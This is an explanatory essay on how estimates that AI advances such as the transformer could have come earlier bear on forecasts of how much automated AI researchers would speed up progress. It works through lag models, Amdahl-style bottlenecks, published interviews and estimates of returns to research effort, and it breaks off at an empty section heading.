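# What the possible earlier invention of AI breakthroughs says about how much automated researchers would speed up AI progress

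## The inference from past delays to future speed

An early-invention estimate is a judgment of how many years sooner researchers could have made an advance in artificial intelligence (AI), using the computers and data available at the earlier time. The usual example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It dates from 2017, but some people think researchers could have invented it years earlier. Such estimates affect how much people expect AI to speed up if AI systems take over the research. People who think good ideas used to go unnoticed for years tend to expect that a vast new supply of researchers would speed up progress a lot. Others think the same history shows that researchers find ideas once computers are powerful enough to make them useful, and they expect the new researchers to spend much of their time waiting for computers.

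### Research labour and research compute

Most AI research today concerns neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers (parameters) that a computer sets during training by processing large amounts of data. To improve a network, a researcher proposes a change, codes it, trains a network with it and interprets the result. Eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities described much the same loop of hypothesis, experiment and result in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024). Forming hypotheses seemed to take them relatively little time, but coding and debugging took a lot. One of them had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single technique.

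The loop uses research labour and research compute. Research labour is the thinking, coding and analysis done by people or AI systems. Research compute is the computing power available for experiments and training runs. Experiments range from small networks on a single chip to near-frontier experiments, which use a sizeable fraction (for example, 1%) of the computation of the largest current training run.

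An automated researcher, meaning an AI system that can do the whole job of a human AI researcher, would add research labour but would not by itself add research compute. The speedup factor is how many times faster AI progress would run than with human researchers alone. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies guessed at this factor. They were asked to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, which would raise labour 900-fold, while research compute grew only at its usual rate. Their guesses ranged from 2 to 20, and most of them said the main obstacle would be the time experiments take to run. Five people's guesses cannot establish the true factor, but the gap between 900 and 20 illustrates the question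 in dispute, which is how much extra labour would speed up progress if compute grew no faster than usual.

A large speedup might also lead to further speedups. If AI systems find better algorithms, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then find still better algorithms. If this process makes progress accelerate without more hardware, it is called a software intelligence explosion. It would not have to wait for new chip factories and data centres, which take years to build. A speedup alone would not be enough, because each round of improvement must also make the next one come faster, even as the easier discoveries run out.

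For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that AI could improve itself recursively but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more doubtful of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The interviewers invited 182 people and partly sought out those who had already written on the subject, so the sample probably leans towards researchers who take the idea seriously.

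### Algorithmic progress and the transformer

Algorithmic progress is improvement in what people can achieve with a fixed amount of computing power. It is easiest to measure as the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that this computation halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a little under a threefold reduction each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a reduction of 2 to 6 times a year, about the same range as that interval implies. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The normal rate of progress, against which any speed-up would be measured, is therefore rather uncertain.

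*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network for sequences such as text. Each position in the sequence can draw directly on the others through attention, a mechanism that weighs how relevant they are to it. The recurrent networks that were standard before the transformer had to process positions one at a time rather than in parallel.

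The common unit for measuring an advance is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the advance cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it to compare very different kinds of improvement by asking how much extra training compute would have raised performance by the same amount. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it exactly for an old training method A, a new method A′ and an amount of computation C. The compute-equivalent gain f(C) is the number for which A′ performs as well with C/f(C) of computation as A does with C. If f(C) is 10, the new method needs a tenth of the computation to match the old one.

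The gain is a function of C because it can vary with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and compared them with the LSTM, a leading recurrent network before 2017. The transformer's gain was about 8 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a more demanding one. An advance is scale-dependent if its gain grows with the amount of computation, so someone testing it on a small computer sees only part of its value.

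### What it means to say that an advance could have come sooner

Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger transformer in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips. By their figures, the run took about a sixth of the computation that an earlier, recurrent system had used for the same English-to-French translation task, and the transformer translated better. Since others had already used more computing power on a worse design, one might estimate that the transformer could have been invented earlier.

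The estimate requires two dates for each advance, its feasibility date and its discovery date. The feasibility date is when someone could first have afforded the hardware and data to find and test the advance. The lag is the number of years between the two dates. Finding an advance takes more than one successful training run. For the transformer, that run took three and a half days, but *Attention Is All You Need* says that one contributor alone tuned and evaluated "countless model variants". Gwern's *You Could've Invented Transformers* sketches an imaginary route to the transformer from much older language models, in which each step fixes a flaw in the previous one. Gwern offers the route as a teaching device, says that the real discovery took a huge amount of trial and error, and describes one step, the move to attention across the whole sequence, as the trickiest and far from obvious.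 The route looks short in hindsight but may have looked quite different to researchers in 2012.

The blogger Dynomight estimated how long it would have taken to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI transformer that learned to predict the next piece of a text, on BlueGene/L, the most powerful computer in the world in 2005. Training GPT-2 took roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and by November 2005 BlueGene/L could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁴ a second. At that rate, training would have taken about 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days, on a machine built about thirteen years before GPT-2.

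That calculation assumes that the computer runs at full speed throughout; at a quarter of that speed, the run takes more than five months. BlueGene/L cost $290 million and belonged to a laboratory that worked on nuclear weapons. One of the blogger's readers doubted that anybody in 2005 could have gathered the 40 gigabytes of text that GPT-2 was trained on. The 41 days also cover only a single run of a design that people would still have had to discover, since nobody in 2005 knew of the transformer or several other techniques in the recipe. So thirteen years is better read as an upper limit on the lag than as the lag itself.

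Progress is idea-limited when it is held up because nobody has yet thought of, or pursued, the right idea, and compute-limited when it is held up because the computing power to find, test or use the idea is not yet available. An idea that somebody could have tested with little computing power, but that helped only on much larger machines, was compute-limited in its use. This borderline case is common because scale-dependent advances tend to fall into it.

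### Two thought experiments about 2008

The disagreement predates the transformer. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began debating on their shared blog whether an AI that improves itself could race ahead of the rest of the world, and they debated it again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as clever as a human one. Hanson held that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, reviewed their predictions and judged Hanson's more accurate on this point. Its main evidence was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network from which people usually date the rise of deep learning. AlexNet succeeded largely because it ran on graphics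 chips.

A commenter under the post disagreed, using two thought experiments. In the first, someone sends back to 2008 the recipe for the smallest GPT model that works, perhaps one with six billion parameters. The commenter expected people to join existing graphics chips into a supercomputer, or have factories make special chips, and to get the model working in less than a year. In the second, someone sends back today's computers but no recipe. The commenter suspected that researchers would still take many years to reach GPT-3, the much larger successor of GPT-2. They would save some time because their small training runs would finish sooner. But deciding what to try, writing the code and analysing the results takes longer than waiting for the computer, and faster computers would not speed up that work.

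Sending the recipe is meant to show that hardware was not the obstacle, but it tests only whether the computers of 2008 could have run the finished method. The recipe depends on the results of all the experiments that went into finding it, including the failures, and some of those experiments may have been beyond any computer of 2008. Success within a year would therefore not show whether anyone could have found the recipe at the time.

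The thought experiment of sending better computers to researchers in 2008 is meant to show that more computing power would not have produced the idea quickly. It improves the researchers' equipment but keeps their number the same. If they would still have taken many years, then research labour was scarce in 2008 even for people with plenty of compute. The thought experiment does not show how fast a much larger number of researchers would have progressed with the old equipment.

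For automated researchers, the relevant question is how long it takes to discover a method they don't already know. A comparable test would send a million able researchers who have never heard of a transformer back to 2008, give them that year's computers, and measure how long they take to invent it. One could accept both of the commenter's guesses and still think the million would get stuck, if the recipe was much harder to discover than to follow. Both guesses are also uncertain, and the commenter made an exception for the most recent period, when a lack of chips had begun to delay some experiments at the leading companies.

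### The inference and its rival, step by step

The argument from past delays to future speed runs as follows.

1. The advance was feasible earlier. Someone could have afforded to find and test it years before its discovery.
2. The missing input was thought. During the lag, progress was idea-limited.
3. Automated researchers would supply thought in very large amounts.
4. So with automated researchers, AI progress would speed up by some factor.

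The sceptic's argument has the same structure. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues for the first step, and the second step applies that point to automated researchers.

1. The essential ideas were early. Claude Shannon described the statistical prediction of text in 1948, and Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, the ancestor of today's artificial neurons, in 1957.
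2. The missing input was computing power. Better algorithms and larger datasets follow from it, because impressive results show which ideas deserve attention and draw in people and money.
3. Automated researchers would supply thought, and computing power would stay scarce.
4. So AI progress would go on at roughly the pace that computing power allows, and the speedup factor would be small.

MIT FutureTech estimated the cost of the second step. Training a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's large models, would have cost about $9 billion trillion on 1946 hardware, $12 billion on 2012 hardware and $105 million on 2026 hardware. These figures cover a single training run and exclude the cost of the data and the search for the algorithms. The 1946 price rules out early invention for the whole first era of computing. The 2012 price supports the sceptic less, since a government or a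 very large company could have paid it.

Each step is disputed for different reasons. At step 1, people disagree about whether an advance was feasible as long as someone could have paid for one successful run, or only if the computers of the time could also have shown that the idea was worth pursuing. This matters most for advances that depend on scale, because a small experiment may understate the value of the most important ideas.

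The two chains contradict each other directly at step 2, which is a question about history and may have no clear answer. In Dynomight's account of how language models came about, cheaper computing allowed more experiments, promising results drew in more researchers, and the researchers brought more ideas and money. If that is right, a shortage of computing power was part of the reason thought was missing in the early years.

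Both sides agree that automated researchers would supply thinking. They disagree at step 3 about how far better-chosen experiments, fewer bugs and cleverer use of small training runs can substitute for missing research compute.

Step 4 has two problems. First, a lag is a number of years and a speedup factor is a ratio, so converting one into the other requires further assumptions, such as how much research labour went into the field during the lag. Second, the conclusion assumes that the present resembles the past, with a backlog of feasible but undiscovered advances large enough to keep a huge new workforce busy. A long lag for the transformer is evidence that such a backlog existed before 2017, when far fewer people were looking.

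## How a delay in years becomes a speedup factor

A long lag need not mean slow progress. A newspaper that reaches a remote island five days late still arrives once a day. If the mail gets faster, the islanders receive several old issues at once, then go back to getting one a day. AI research could be similar. If researchers find every advance five years after it becomes feasible, the field is five years behind what its computers allow, but it advances as fast as a field with no lag.

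Delays can also slow a field down if researchers cannot start looking for one advance until they have found another. Each delay then postpones all the advances that follow, so shortening the delays produces a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Two simple models, with round numbers chosen for illustration, show how much the effect of the same delay can vary.

### Independent lags

Suppose computing power grows steadily and makes new advances feasible at a steady rate. Call the advances that become feasible in one year "a year of progress". Suppose also that researchers find each advance L years after it becomes feasible, and that no advance depends on any other. In this independent-lag model, researchers make one year of progress per year whatever the value of L, and there is always a backlog of L years of progress that is feasible but not yet found.

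Suppose L is five years, and automated researchers arrive who search 30 times faster. The lag falls to a thirtieth of five years, or two months. For the first two months, the researchers work through the backlog at 30 times the old pace. After that, they can find new advances only as growing compute makes them feasible. Over the first year, the known advances go from those feasible five years before the year began to those feasible two months before it ended. That is 5 + 1 − 1/6, or about 5.8, years of progress. Each later year brings one year of progress.

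If search runs k times faster, the first T years bring T + L(1 − 1/k) years of progress, provided that T is longer than the new lag. The second term is a one-time gain, here 4.8 years. The speedup factor in this example is 30 over the first two months, 5.8 over the first year and about 1.5 over the first ten years, so a forecast of a speedup factor is ambiguous unless it gives the period.

Making the automated researchers even faster hardly helps. With infinitely fast search, the first year would bring 6 years of progress instead of 5.8. The length of the lag matters much more. A two-year lag gives 2.9 years of progress in the first year, and a ten-year lag gives 10.7.

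If compute stops growing on the day the automated researchers arrive, they find the five-year backlog of advances in two months and then find nothing more. Human researchers would have taken five years to find the same advances on the same computers. So this backlog could produce a few months of startlingly fast progress, but it could not sustain a software intelligence explosion.

The closest published relative of this model is by Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In their model, improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while AI agents pick quickly but reach only a share h of the apples, those on the lower branches. If people put in effort x at rate r, and agents put in effort y at rate s, the share of apples left on the tree is

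h·e^(−rx − sy) + (1 − h)·e^(−rx).

The agents' effort y appears only in the first term, so agents can't remove apples from the upper branches, however much effort they put in. The most efficient plan is to use agents until their returns fall to the human level and then switch back to people. People then remove the same fraction of the remaining apples per unit of effort as before. Cunningham and Shetty call the result a one-time jump and contrast it with standard economic models of AI research, in which better AI permanently raises the rate of progress. A new generation of agents that can reach higher would bring another jump.

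The agents in the apple-picking model stop because their ability is limited, while the researchers in the independent-lag model stop because their compute is limited. An automated researcher can by definition do whatever a human researcher can, so h = 1 and the ability limit would disappear, but the compute limit would remain.

Some evidence suggests that backlogs exist even in well-studied software. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment in March 2026 in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve the training of a small language model. In about two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had worked on the same program by hand and missed them. They were mostly small adjustments, though, and Cunningham and Shetty read the evidence at the time as showing that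 running an agent for a second round did not produce another gain of the same size.

### Chained lags

Suppose instead that advances form a single chain, and that researchers can begin the search for each one only after finding the one before. The time between two discoveries then has two parts. One is search, which more research labour can shorten. The other is everything that takes the same time however many researchers there are, such as a long training run. Let f be the share of past time that went into search. If search now runs k times faster, what used to take one year takes (1 − f) + f/k years, so

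speedup factor = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

With f = 0.5, search took six months of each year in the old process. Making search 30 times as fast (k = 30) cuts those six months to six days and leaves the other six months unchanged, so progress runs 1.9 times as fast. With f = 0.9, it runs 7.7 times as fast. These speedups last, unlike the burst from independent lags. However large k is, the speedup stays below 1/(1 − f), which is 2 in the first example and 10 in the second.

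Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law, which gives the speed of a whole system when only some of its parts get faster. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies a version of it to research in general. If a third of research spending goes on machines, and the other tasks are a serious bottleneck, infinitely productive machines would raise the rate of progress only 2.25-fold. The chained-lag formula with f = 1/3 gives a lower ceiling of 1.5. The ceilings differ because Jones lets the laboratory spend the money it no longer needs for machines on more staff, which speeds up the remaining tasks by another factor of 1.5. So the ceiling is higher when money saved on search can buy more of the other scarce inputs.

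It is also higher if researchers change how they work. Kwa (2026), also of METR, considers a researcher who used to spend half their time coding. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, infinitely fast coding could at most double both the researcher's output and the amount of code. But Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, so they had evidently begun to use far more code for each hour of other work. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone had made a researcher there about 2.5 times as productive, which is above the ceiling of 2 that fixed proportions would imply. The estimate could be too high if much of the new code is verbose or barely useful. Still, a value of f taken from the past reflects an old way of working, which people have reason to change when one part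 of the work becomes much faster.

The formula can overstate the speedup because it assumes that the time outside search is the same length whenever it begins. This is true of a training run but not of a wait for better chips. If the next advance needs a computer that will exist only in 2030, finding the previous advance early just makes the wait longer. Suppose discoveries used to come once a year, after six months of waiting for hardware and six months of search. With search 30 times faster, each discovery comes almost six months earlier, but they still come once a year because the hardware arrives no sooner. In that case, chained lags produce a small one-time gain, much as independent lags do.

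The lag of a single advance is also not enough to determine f. Suppose the hardware for four advances is ready in year 0, and each advance takes three years to find once the previous one is known. Their lags are 3, 6, 9 and 12 years. The last advance came 12 years after its hardware was ready, but researchers spent nine of those years finding the three advances before it. Adding up the lags would give 30 years of delay, when only 12 years passed. Hardware never delayed any of the advances, so f is 1, and a search 30 times faster would have found all four in under five months.

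Real research mixes the two patterns. Cunningham and Shetty discuss a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. In November 2024, one of them cut the time by 8% by borrowing a way of connecting distant layers of a network from a 2015 computer vision design. People could presumably have tried this on transformers years earlier, so it looks like an item from a backlog. But later records built on it, which fits the chain pattern.

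How much progress a backlog would allow on fixed hardware depends on this mixture. Suppose each advance makes possible, on average, m others that need no better computers. A five-year backlog then leads to 5/(1 − m) years of progress in total, which is 10 years if m is 0.5 and 25 years if m is 0.8. If m is 1 or more, the supply never runs out. The length of past lags gives no direct information about m.

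Even an endless chain of lags does not necessarily produce an explosion. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) counts growth as an explosion only if it keeps accelerating. This rules out both the temporary rise that independent lags produce and the shift to a new constant rate that chained lags with a fixed k produce. An explosion would require the search to keep getting faster and the time outside search to shrink too.

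Both models also assume that advances stay equally hard to find. In fields where each discovery makes the next one harder, Jones expects a surge in AI ability to speed up progress more at first than in the long run.

### From more researchers to faster search

The factor k is how many times faster the search goes. It is usually much smaller than the factor by which the number of researchers grows, because people working in parallel often try the same thing or wait for each other's results. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect and usually describe it by raising the number of researchers to an exponent between 0 and 1. If the exponent is 0.5, 900 times as many researchers search 900^0.5 = 30 times as fast.

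AI agents also duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents rewrote a software library in assembly language, a low-level programming language. Although the agents could see each other's notes and finished attempts, two of them built the same two features within 13 minutes of each other, and the second copies added nothing to the best score. The first time, neither agent could yet see what the other was doing. The second time, one agent had announced its plan in the shared notes, but the other would have had to reread the right note to learn of it. These two cases, in a run of 290 attempts, show how duplication arises but not how much effort it wastes on average.

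Better organisation can reduce this loss. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), research agents on a fixed budget stopped improving whether a single agent ran for longer or more agents ran in parallel. Teams of four agents that shared progress and discarded some of what they had learned beat strong parallel teams by 10% on average, which is a small gain compared with the gap between 30 and 900.

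Nobody has measured the exponent for AI research at this scale. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to additional inputs in research and development generally. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use assumptions equivalent to an exponent of 0.7 when an AI company grows from 800 to 4,000 staff, and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. Under these assumptions, a 250-fold increase in staff speeds up research about tenfold. They meant the 0.3 exponent as a cautious allowance for crowding and did not derive it from data.

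The table applies exponents in this range to 900 times as many researchers, and puts the resulting k into the chained-lag formula.

| Exponent | How many times faster search runs (k) | Speedup if f = 0.5 | Speedup if f = 0.9 | Speedup if f = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 117 | 2.0 | 9.3 | 54 |
| Ceiling | unlimited | 2 | 10 | 100 |

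If search took up half of past time, the exponent makes almost no difference, because even the slowest of these searches is fast enough to leave the other half as the main obstacle. The exponent matters a great deal if search took up nearly all of that time. Disagreements about duplicated work may therefore affect the forecast only for people who believe that search was by far the main constraint.

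A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast does not duplicate anyone's work, as extra researchers do, so the thinking part of the search goes 30 times as fast. In Forethought's interviews, the 900-fold increase in labour came from 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. If the exponent of 0.5 applies only to the copies, k is 30 × 30^0.5, or about 164. In the chained-lag model, the interviewees' lowest guess at the speedup factor, 2, then corresponds to f of about 50%, and their highest, 20, to f of about 96%. Even the lowest guess therefore implies a large role for search, and the highest implies that everything else takes only about two weeks a year.

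### The time that experiments need

Faster thinking can't shorten all of the search, because researchers also have to run experiments and wait for the results. Suppose each advance in a chain took 12 months, of which 10.8 months, or 90%, were search. If experiments took two of the search months, the other 8.8 were thinking, coding and analysis. Speeding up those 8.8 months 30-fold reduces them to about nine days. Adding the two months of experiments and the 1.2 months outside search gives about 3.5 months per advance. The speedup factor is then 3.4, compared with 7.7 if the whole search were 30 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would raise it only to 3.75.

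The whole process canntake no less time than this wait. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, further automation of coding likewise matters less and less as a company runs short of compute for experiments. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines the effect on a loop in which each AI system helps to build the next. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of improvements can build on one another within a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, since each improvement might be bigger than the last, but it could not approach infinity at a definite date. The chained-lag model holds the size of each step constant, so it leaves out the possibility that improvements get bigger.

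If the lags are independent, the experiments can run in parallel, and the difficulty is finding enough computers. Kwa puts the current growth of compute at threefold a year. If compute had grown at that rate for the past five years, today's machines would need about 11 months to repeat all the computation done in that time. So if clearing a five-year backlog takes as much computation as the last five years did, the burst would last about 11 months instead of two, even with every machine devoted to it.

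The floor can fall somewhat, because more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given kind of experiment, and good researchers may need fewer experiments for each discovery. How much researchers can save in these ways has to be determined empirically, and it affects the speedup at least as much as the number of researchers does.

### What an early-invention estimate has to specify

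To turn the claim that the transformer could have come five years earlier into a forecast, we need to estimate the current lag, which may have shrunk as the field grew. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, which would make it 28 times as large after four years. If search speed scales with staff size to the power of 0.5, the search would run about five times as fast, and a five-year lag would fall to about 11 months. In the independent-lag model, automated researchers would then make 1.9 years of progress in their first year instead of 5.8. This calculation assumes that the added staff look for the same sort of advance and that such advances have not become harder to find, and either assumption could be wrong.

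The estimate also depends on whether lags chain, so that a delay in one advance delays the ones that build on it. A study of one famous advance cannot settle this, because it would also have to cover the earlier advances, when each became known, and what people were doing in between. The forecast is a one-time gain of some number of years if lags are independent, and a lasting speedup factor that depends on f if they chain.

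Whether more researchers would have shortened the delay depends on what caused it. If nobody had thought of the idea, a larger workforce would probably have found it sooner. If several people had thought of it but lacked the computing power to show that it worked, more researchers would have had the idea, but they couldn't have shown that it worked either. If the idea was known and testable but unfashionable, much would depend on whether the extra researchers shared the prevailing view of it.

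Finally, the forecast depends on whether compute keeps growing. Past lags come from decades when compute grew almost continuously, and every backlog included some advances that new machines had just made feasible. A software intelligence explosion has to happen without that growth. If lags are independent, growing compute gives 5.8 years of progress in the first year and one in each later year, while fixed compute gives 5 years of progress in total.

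## The case for a large speedup

People who expect a large speedup usually think that AI has been short of research labour for most of its history, and that more labour would have brought advances sooner. Ideas that would have worked on existing computers went unused for years. For example, a computer vision design from 2015 sped up the training of GPT-2 when someone applied it in 2024. Some proponents add that many of the biggest advances first proved useful in tiny experiments.

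AI companies can be short of labour despite having billions to spend because, as Greenblatt and Lifland point out, they can't simply pay more to get employees who think faster or are much better. No company has ever been able to hire a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast, so the present balance between people and chips doesn't show how much a company would gain from one.

Automation would supply such researchers in large numbers. Training an AI system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can then run many copies. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a leading model's training chips could already run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that this would rise to many millions within a few years. Chan, Winter and colleagues put the eventual workforce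 of a single company at the equivalent of millions of top researchers or more in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), compared with the thousands of people leading companies employ now.

The first automated researchers might be much less efficient. If an AI system has to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies amount to only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect the thinking time required to fall soon afterwards. They think the efficiency of AI software currently doubles about every six months, and they roughly guess it would then double every month or two, a speedup of three to six times.

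### A company with slower researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the speedup by first asking about a slowdown. They imagine three AI companies with the same total compute, equal to ten million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year. The last two rows of the table follow from the others.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
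| Quality of staff | nobody above today's median | mixed | all world-class |
| Total labour (person-years) | about 16 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| Chip-years per person-year | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after automation, with 200,000 AI copies that each think 50 times as fast as a person, doing 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. SlowCorp's employees have a week to use a year's worth of computation.

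Greenblatt, who wrote most of the argument, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. NormalCorp has 50 times SlowCorp's working time and 5 times its staff. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's working time and 50 times its staff, with the larger increase in staff meant to allow for the extra duplication in a huge workforce. So if NormalCorp progresses at least 10 times as fast as SlowCorp, AutomatedCorp should have a similar or larger advantage over NormalCorp, and his best guess is that it would be 20 times as fast. By the same argument, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little speedup from AutomatedCorp.

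Greenblatt's argument reverses an early-invention judgment. It holds the computers fixed and asks how much later an advance would have come with less research labour, rather than how much sooner with more. Suppose that researchers as slow as SlowCorp's had worked through the 2010s with the computers of the time and had not found the transformer until 2030. Their historians could correctly say that it had been feasible by 2017, because in our world people found it then. This avoids the doubt about hardware that arises when someone says that the transformer could have come in 2012. But the argument compares our field with one that had less labour, and the forecast is about a field with more labour than ours.

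The two steps need not be the same size. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of wheat, which needs both land and water. A field given a hundredth of its usual water yields much less wheat, but a field given a hundred times the usual amount yields hardly any more. The chained-lag formula behaves the same way. If search takes half of a company's time, a year's progress takes 25.5 years when search is 50 times slower, but still takes just over six months when search is 50 times faster. Someone could therefore expect SlowCorp to achieve almost nothing and AutomatedCorp to go only twice as fast as NormalCorp. The steps are equal if progress is instead proportional to labour raised to a fixed power. With a power of 0.5, multiplying or dividing labour by 50 multiplies or divides the rate of progress by about 7.

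Greenblatt and Lifland reply by imagining aliens who have as much compute as we do but think 50 times more slowly, and whose AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. To the aliens, SlowCorp is an ordinary company and NormalCorp is the imaginary fast one. The aliens could argue, as we might, that faster researchers would hardly help, but they would be wrong if SlowCorp is far behind NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland conclude that we should expect a step up in researchers' speed and skill to have about as large an effect as a step down, unless we have specific evidence that the returns to labour run out at about our own level. They think it unlikely that the returns happen to run out there, partly because the compute used in research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012.

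The symmetry is therefore a default for people who lack measurements. In the example where we spend half our time on search, the aliens would spend 98% of theirs on it, and either group could find out its share by recording how it spends its time. Most of the five people Forethought interviewed expected experiments to be the main obstacle, which is weak evidence of the kind that could override the default. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that experiments which varied the amount of labour could override it, but they doubt that anyone can reliably work out the answer just by thinking about how research is done.

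They also discuss some smaller differences between the steps. People can get very little started in a week, so SlowCorp may do badly for reasons that don't apply when a year becomes 50 years. They suggest giving it two weeks to compensate. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp only gains more people of that standard, so if a few exceptional people matter most, the loss is greater than the gain. SlowCorp's methods might also suit a company with more people and fewer chips, which would exaggerate its difficulties.

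Two of Greenblatt and Lifland's assumptions favour a large speedup. The first is that better algorithms will have greatly reduced the compute that experiments need by the time AutomatedCorp exists, which would help a company with only one chip per researcher. They suggest that 100 chips might then train a model roughly as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in a week. The second is that the copies think differently enough from one another that they don't all overlook the same things.

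### Whether the speedup would grow or fade

Even a 20-fold speedup could fade as the easier discoveries run out. Eth and Davidson ask whether it would if hardware stayed fixed. Their answer depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the work done so far) doubles. Software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking, either by running twice as many copies of the AI or by running copies that are better in some way that is worth as much.

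If r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much work as the last. But automated researchers run on the software they improve, so each doubling also doubles the workforce, and every doubling takes the same time. In general, the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last and has twice the workforce to do it, so

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one.

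The multiplier is below 1 when r is above 1, and progress accelerates.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month and needs two papers to double its own efficiency. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 0.6. The first three doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers. The AI writes one, then two, then four papers a month, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, an r of about 1.7. The first three doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months. Each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before, so the total stays under 8 months however many doublings there are.

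Taken literally, the second case produces infinitely good software after 8 months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to stop the process first, though perhaps only after enormous progress. Ord shows that the infinity also depends on the formula used. Economists usually make the rate of progress proportional to a power of the current level, and under that formula any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Under a slightly different formula, growth can outpace every exponential and still be finite at every date.

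Even if r is below 1, software could improve dramatically within a year. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in ten months, and then progress would slow considerably.

Estimating r from past data means comparing how fast a field's research effort grew with how fast its software became more efficient. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers as a proxy for effort in image recognition. They give these central estimates:

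| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch AI's fields to advanced AI, and its 5th to 95th percentile range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. The much cruder estimate for algorithms in general is a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by the growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They then allow for improvements that the efficiency data miss, such as better ways of refining a model after its main training, and for new abilities. Each might as much as double r, so their best guess becomes roughly 1 to 4.

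More recent estimates are similar. Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Eth and Davidson, cite central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives ranges for image recognition, trial-and-error learning and language models that run from below 1 to above 1, and describes the measures of both effort and results as very imperfect, so the historical data are compatible with acceleration but don't establish it.

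### The part that growing compute played

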